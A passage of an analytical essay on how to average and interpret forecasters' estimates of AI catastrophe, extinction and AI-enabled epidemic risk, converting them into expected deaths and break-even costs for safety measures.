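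There is also a good case against the mean. It gives every answer equal weight, which few people would do, and medians have done well on the tournament's questions that have resolved. But the outlier can matter even at a very low weight. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the 21.9% estimate is right should add about 175,000 expected deaths, more than twice the total from the superforecasters' median for all AI catastrophes.

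Another option is the geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root. It gives extremely high answers much less influence, but a single answer of zero makes the mean zero. Leaving out the zeros avoids this, but it ignores the least worried people.

The choice of average makes a large difference for the tournament's answers on AI extinction by 2100. Converted to yearly rates, with experts and superforecasters pooled and zeros left out, the answers have a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of 0.0055%. The highest average is 22 times the lowest. The answer at the 95th percentile is about half a million times the answer at the 5th, so no single average represents the group well.

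### Can anyone judge a 1 in 10,000 chance?

A forecaster's record can show whether things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking forecasts of 0.01% this way would take thousands of questions. Suppose someone gives 0.01% to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose true probability is 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster will look accurate despite being wrong by a factor of ten. It would take about 3,000 questions to reduce that chance to 5%.

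The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show whose tiny probabilities to trust either.

The errors could go in either direction. A change of format lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold, but the new estimates weren't necessarily more accurate. If the format affected superforecasters' estimates even a thousandth as much, 80,000 expected deaths could become 80 or 80 million, a thousandfold change either way.

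People can be inconsistent about larger probabilities as well. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a higher probability to extinction or permanent disempowerment from humans losing control of AI than from AI advances in general, which should include loss of control. An inconsistency of a few percentage points is larger than the whole forecast when the probability is small.

The institute has started work on better methods. One is to measure how reliably different people handle small probabilities, so that researchers can give less weight to those who handle them badly. Another is to ask people whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than some rare event whose frequency is known. Such comparisons might help someone who can't tell 0.01% from 0.1% in the abstract, but they would not help with the harder problem that the answers can't be checked against a known frequency, because no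 AI catastrophe has ever happened.

Uncertainty about a small probability tends to raise the expected deaths, because the right figure can be much further above the estimate than below it. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance that the right figure is 1%. Their overall probability is 0.109%, which gives 870,000 expected deaths instead of 80,000. If they instead thought there was a 10% chance that the right figure was zero, expected deaths would fall only to 72,000.

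### Large disasters and small ones

Smaller AI disasters add very little to total expected deaths, though they are far more likely than catastrophes and forecasts of them are less speculative. The 2026 experts put the chance of a smaller harm event by 2031 at 15.5%. If such an event killed 50 people on average, that would mean about eight expected deaths. If it killed 5,000, the figure would still be under 800.

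*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Neither the epidemic nor the benchmarks would require transformative AI. Both groups expected AI to have these abilities no earlier than 2030, and the study found that they had significantly underestimated AI progress.

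The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, or 5,400 over four and a half years.

| AI disaster | Chance | Fewest deaths counted | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller harm event by 2031 | 15.5% | 50 | 8 |
| Extra epidemics over 4.5 years | 1.2% a year | 100,000 | 5,400 |
| Catastrophe by 2030, slow progress | 0.08% | 800 million | 640,000 |
| Extinction by 2030, 2022 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 8 billion | 8,000 |
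| Extinction by 2030, 2022 AI experts | 0.02% | 8 billion | 1.6 million |

A disaster that kills ten times as many people as another adds more expected deaths unless it is at least ten times less likely. On the rough curve that connects the panel's forecasts for 50 deaths and 800 million deaths, a tenfold rise in deaths lowers the probability by only about 40%, so the larger disaster adds about six times as many expected deaths. The superforecasters' extinction forecast for 2030 is an exception. Extinction would kill ten times as many people as the smallest catastrophe, but they thought it a hundred times less likely, so it adds only a tenth as many expected deaths.

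The epidemic row assumes the fewest possible deaths per epidemic, so it could greatly understate expected deaths. If one in a thousand of the extra epidemics killed 800 million people, those alone would add 9,600 expected deaths a year, eight times the minimum for all the extra epidemics together. A forecast of epidemics with "more than 100,000 deaths" doesn't show how common such extreme cases are.

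Clancy found the same pattern in a model of whether faster science does more good than harm. If new dangers raise the yearly death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points and can't end civilisation, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms. The tournament's forecasts for engineered pandemics are well below that level. If the model includes the small chance that civilisation ends, the answer depends on whether one believes the experts or the superforecasters. Clancy estimates that the experts' figure is 20 times the superforecasters' for yearly deaths and 140 times for extinction.

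When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, superforecasters gave AI the largest share. They did so even though their median probability of 0.5% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 implies at least 4 million expected deaths, 50 times their figure for AI. They put nuclear risk first only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on prevention, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests they thought AI risk was underfunded at the margin. They may also have been thinking about the decades after 2030, when they expected AI to be much more dangerous.

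The figures above imply a few thousand expected deaths by 2030 from smaller disasters, mostly epidemics. Someone who distrusts forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes could reasonably count only these deaths, which would make AI look like an ordinary safety problem, but doing so treats the probability of a catastrophe as zero. That is a much stronger claim than saying that 0.08% is unreliable. A person who is 95% sure that the real risk is negligible, and otherwise accepts the slow-progress forecast, should still expect 32,000 deaths from catastrophes.

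Someone who doubts these forecasts may find it easier to ask how high the probability would have to be to change a decision. For example, suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030. If saving a life is worth $1 million, the measure has to save at least 10,000 lives on average to justify that cost, so expected deaths without it must be at least 20,000. At 800 million deaths per catastrophe, that requires a probability of 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000, which is a quarter of the superforecasters' median. The doubter then has to judge whether the risk is above 1 in 40,000 and whether there is reason to believe the measure would halve it.
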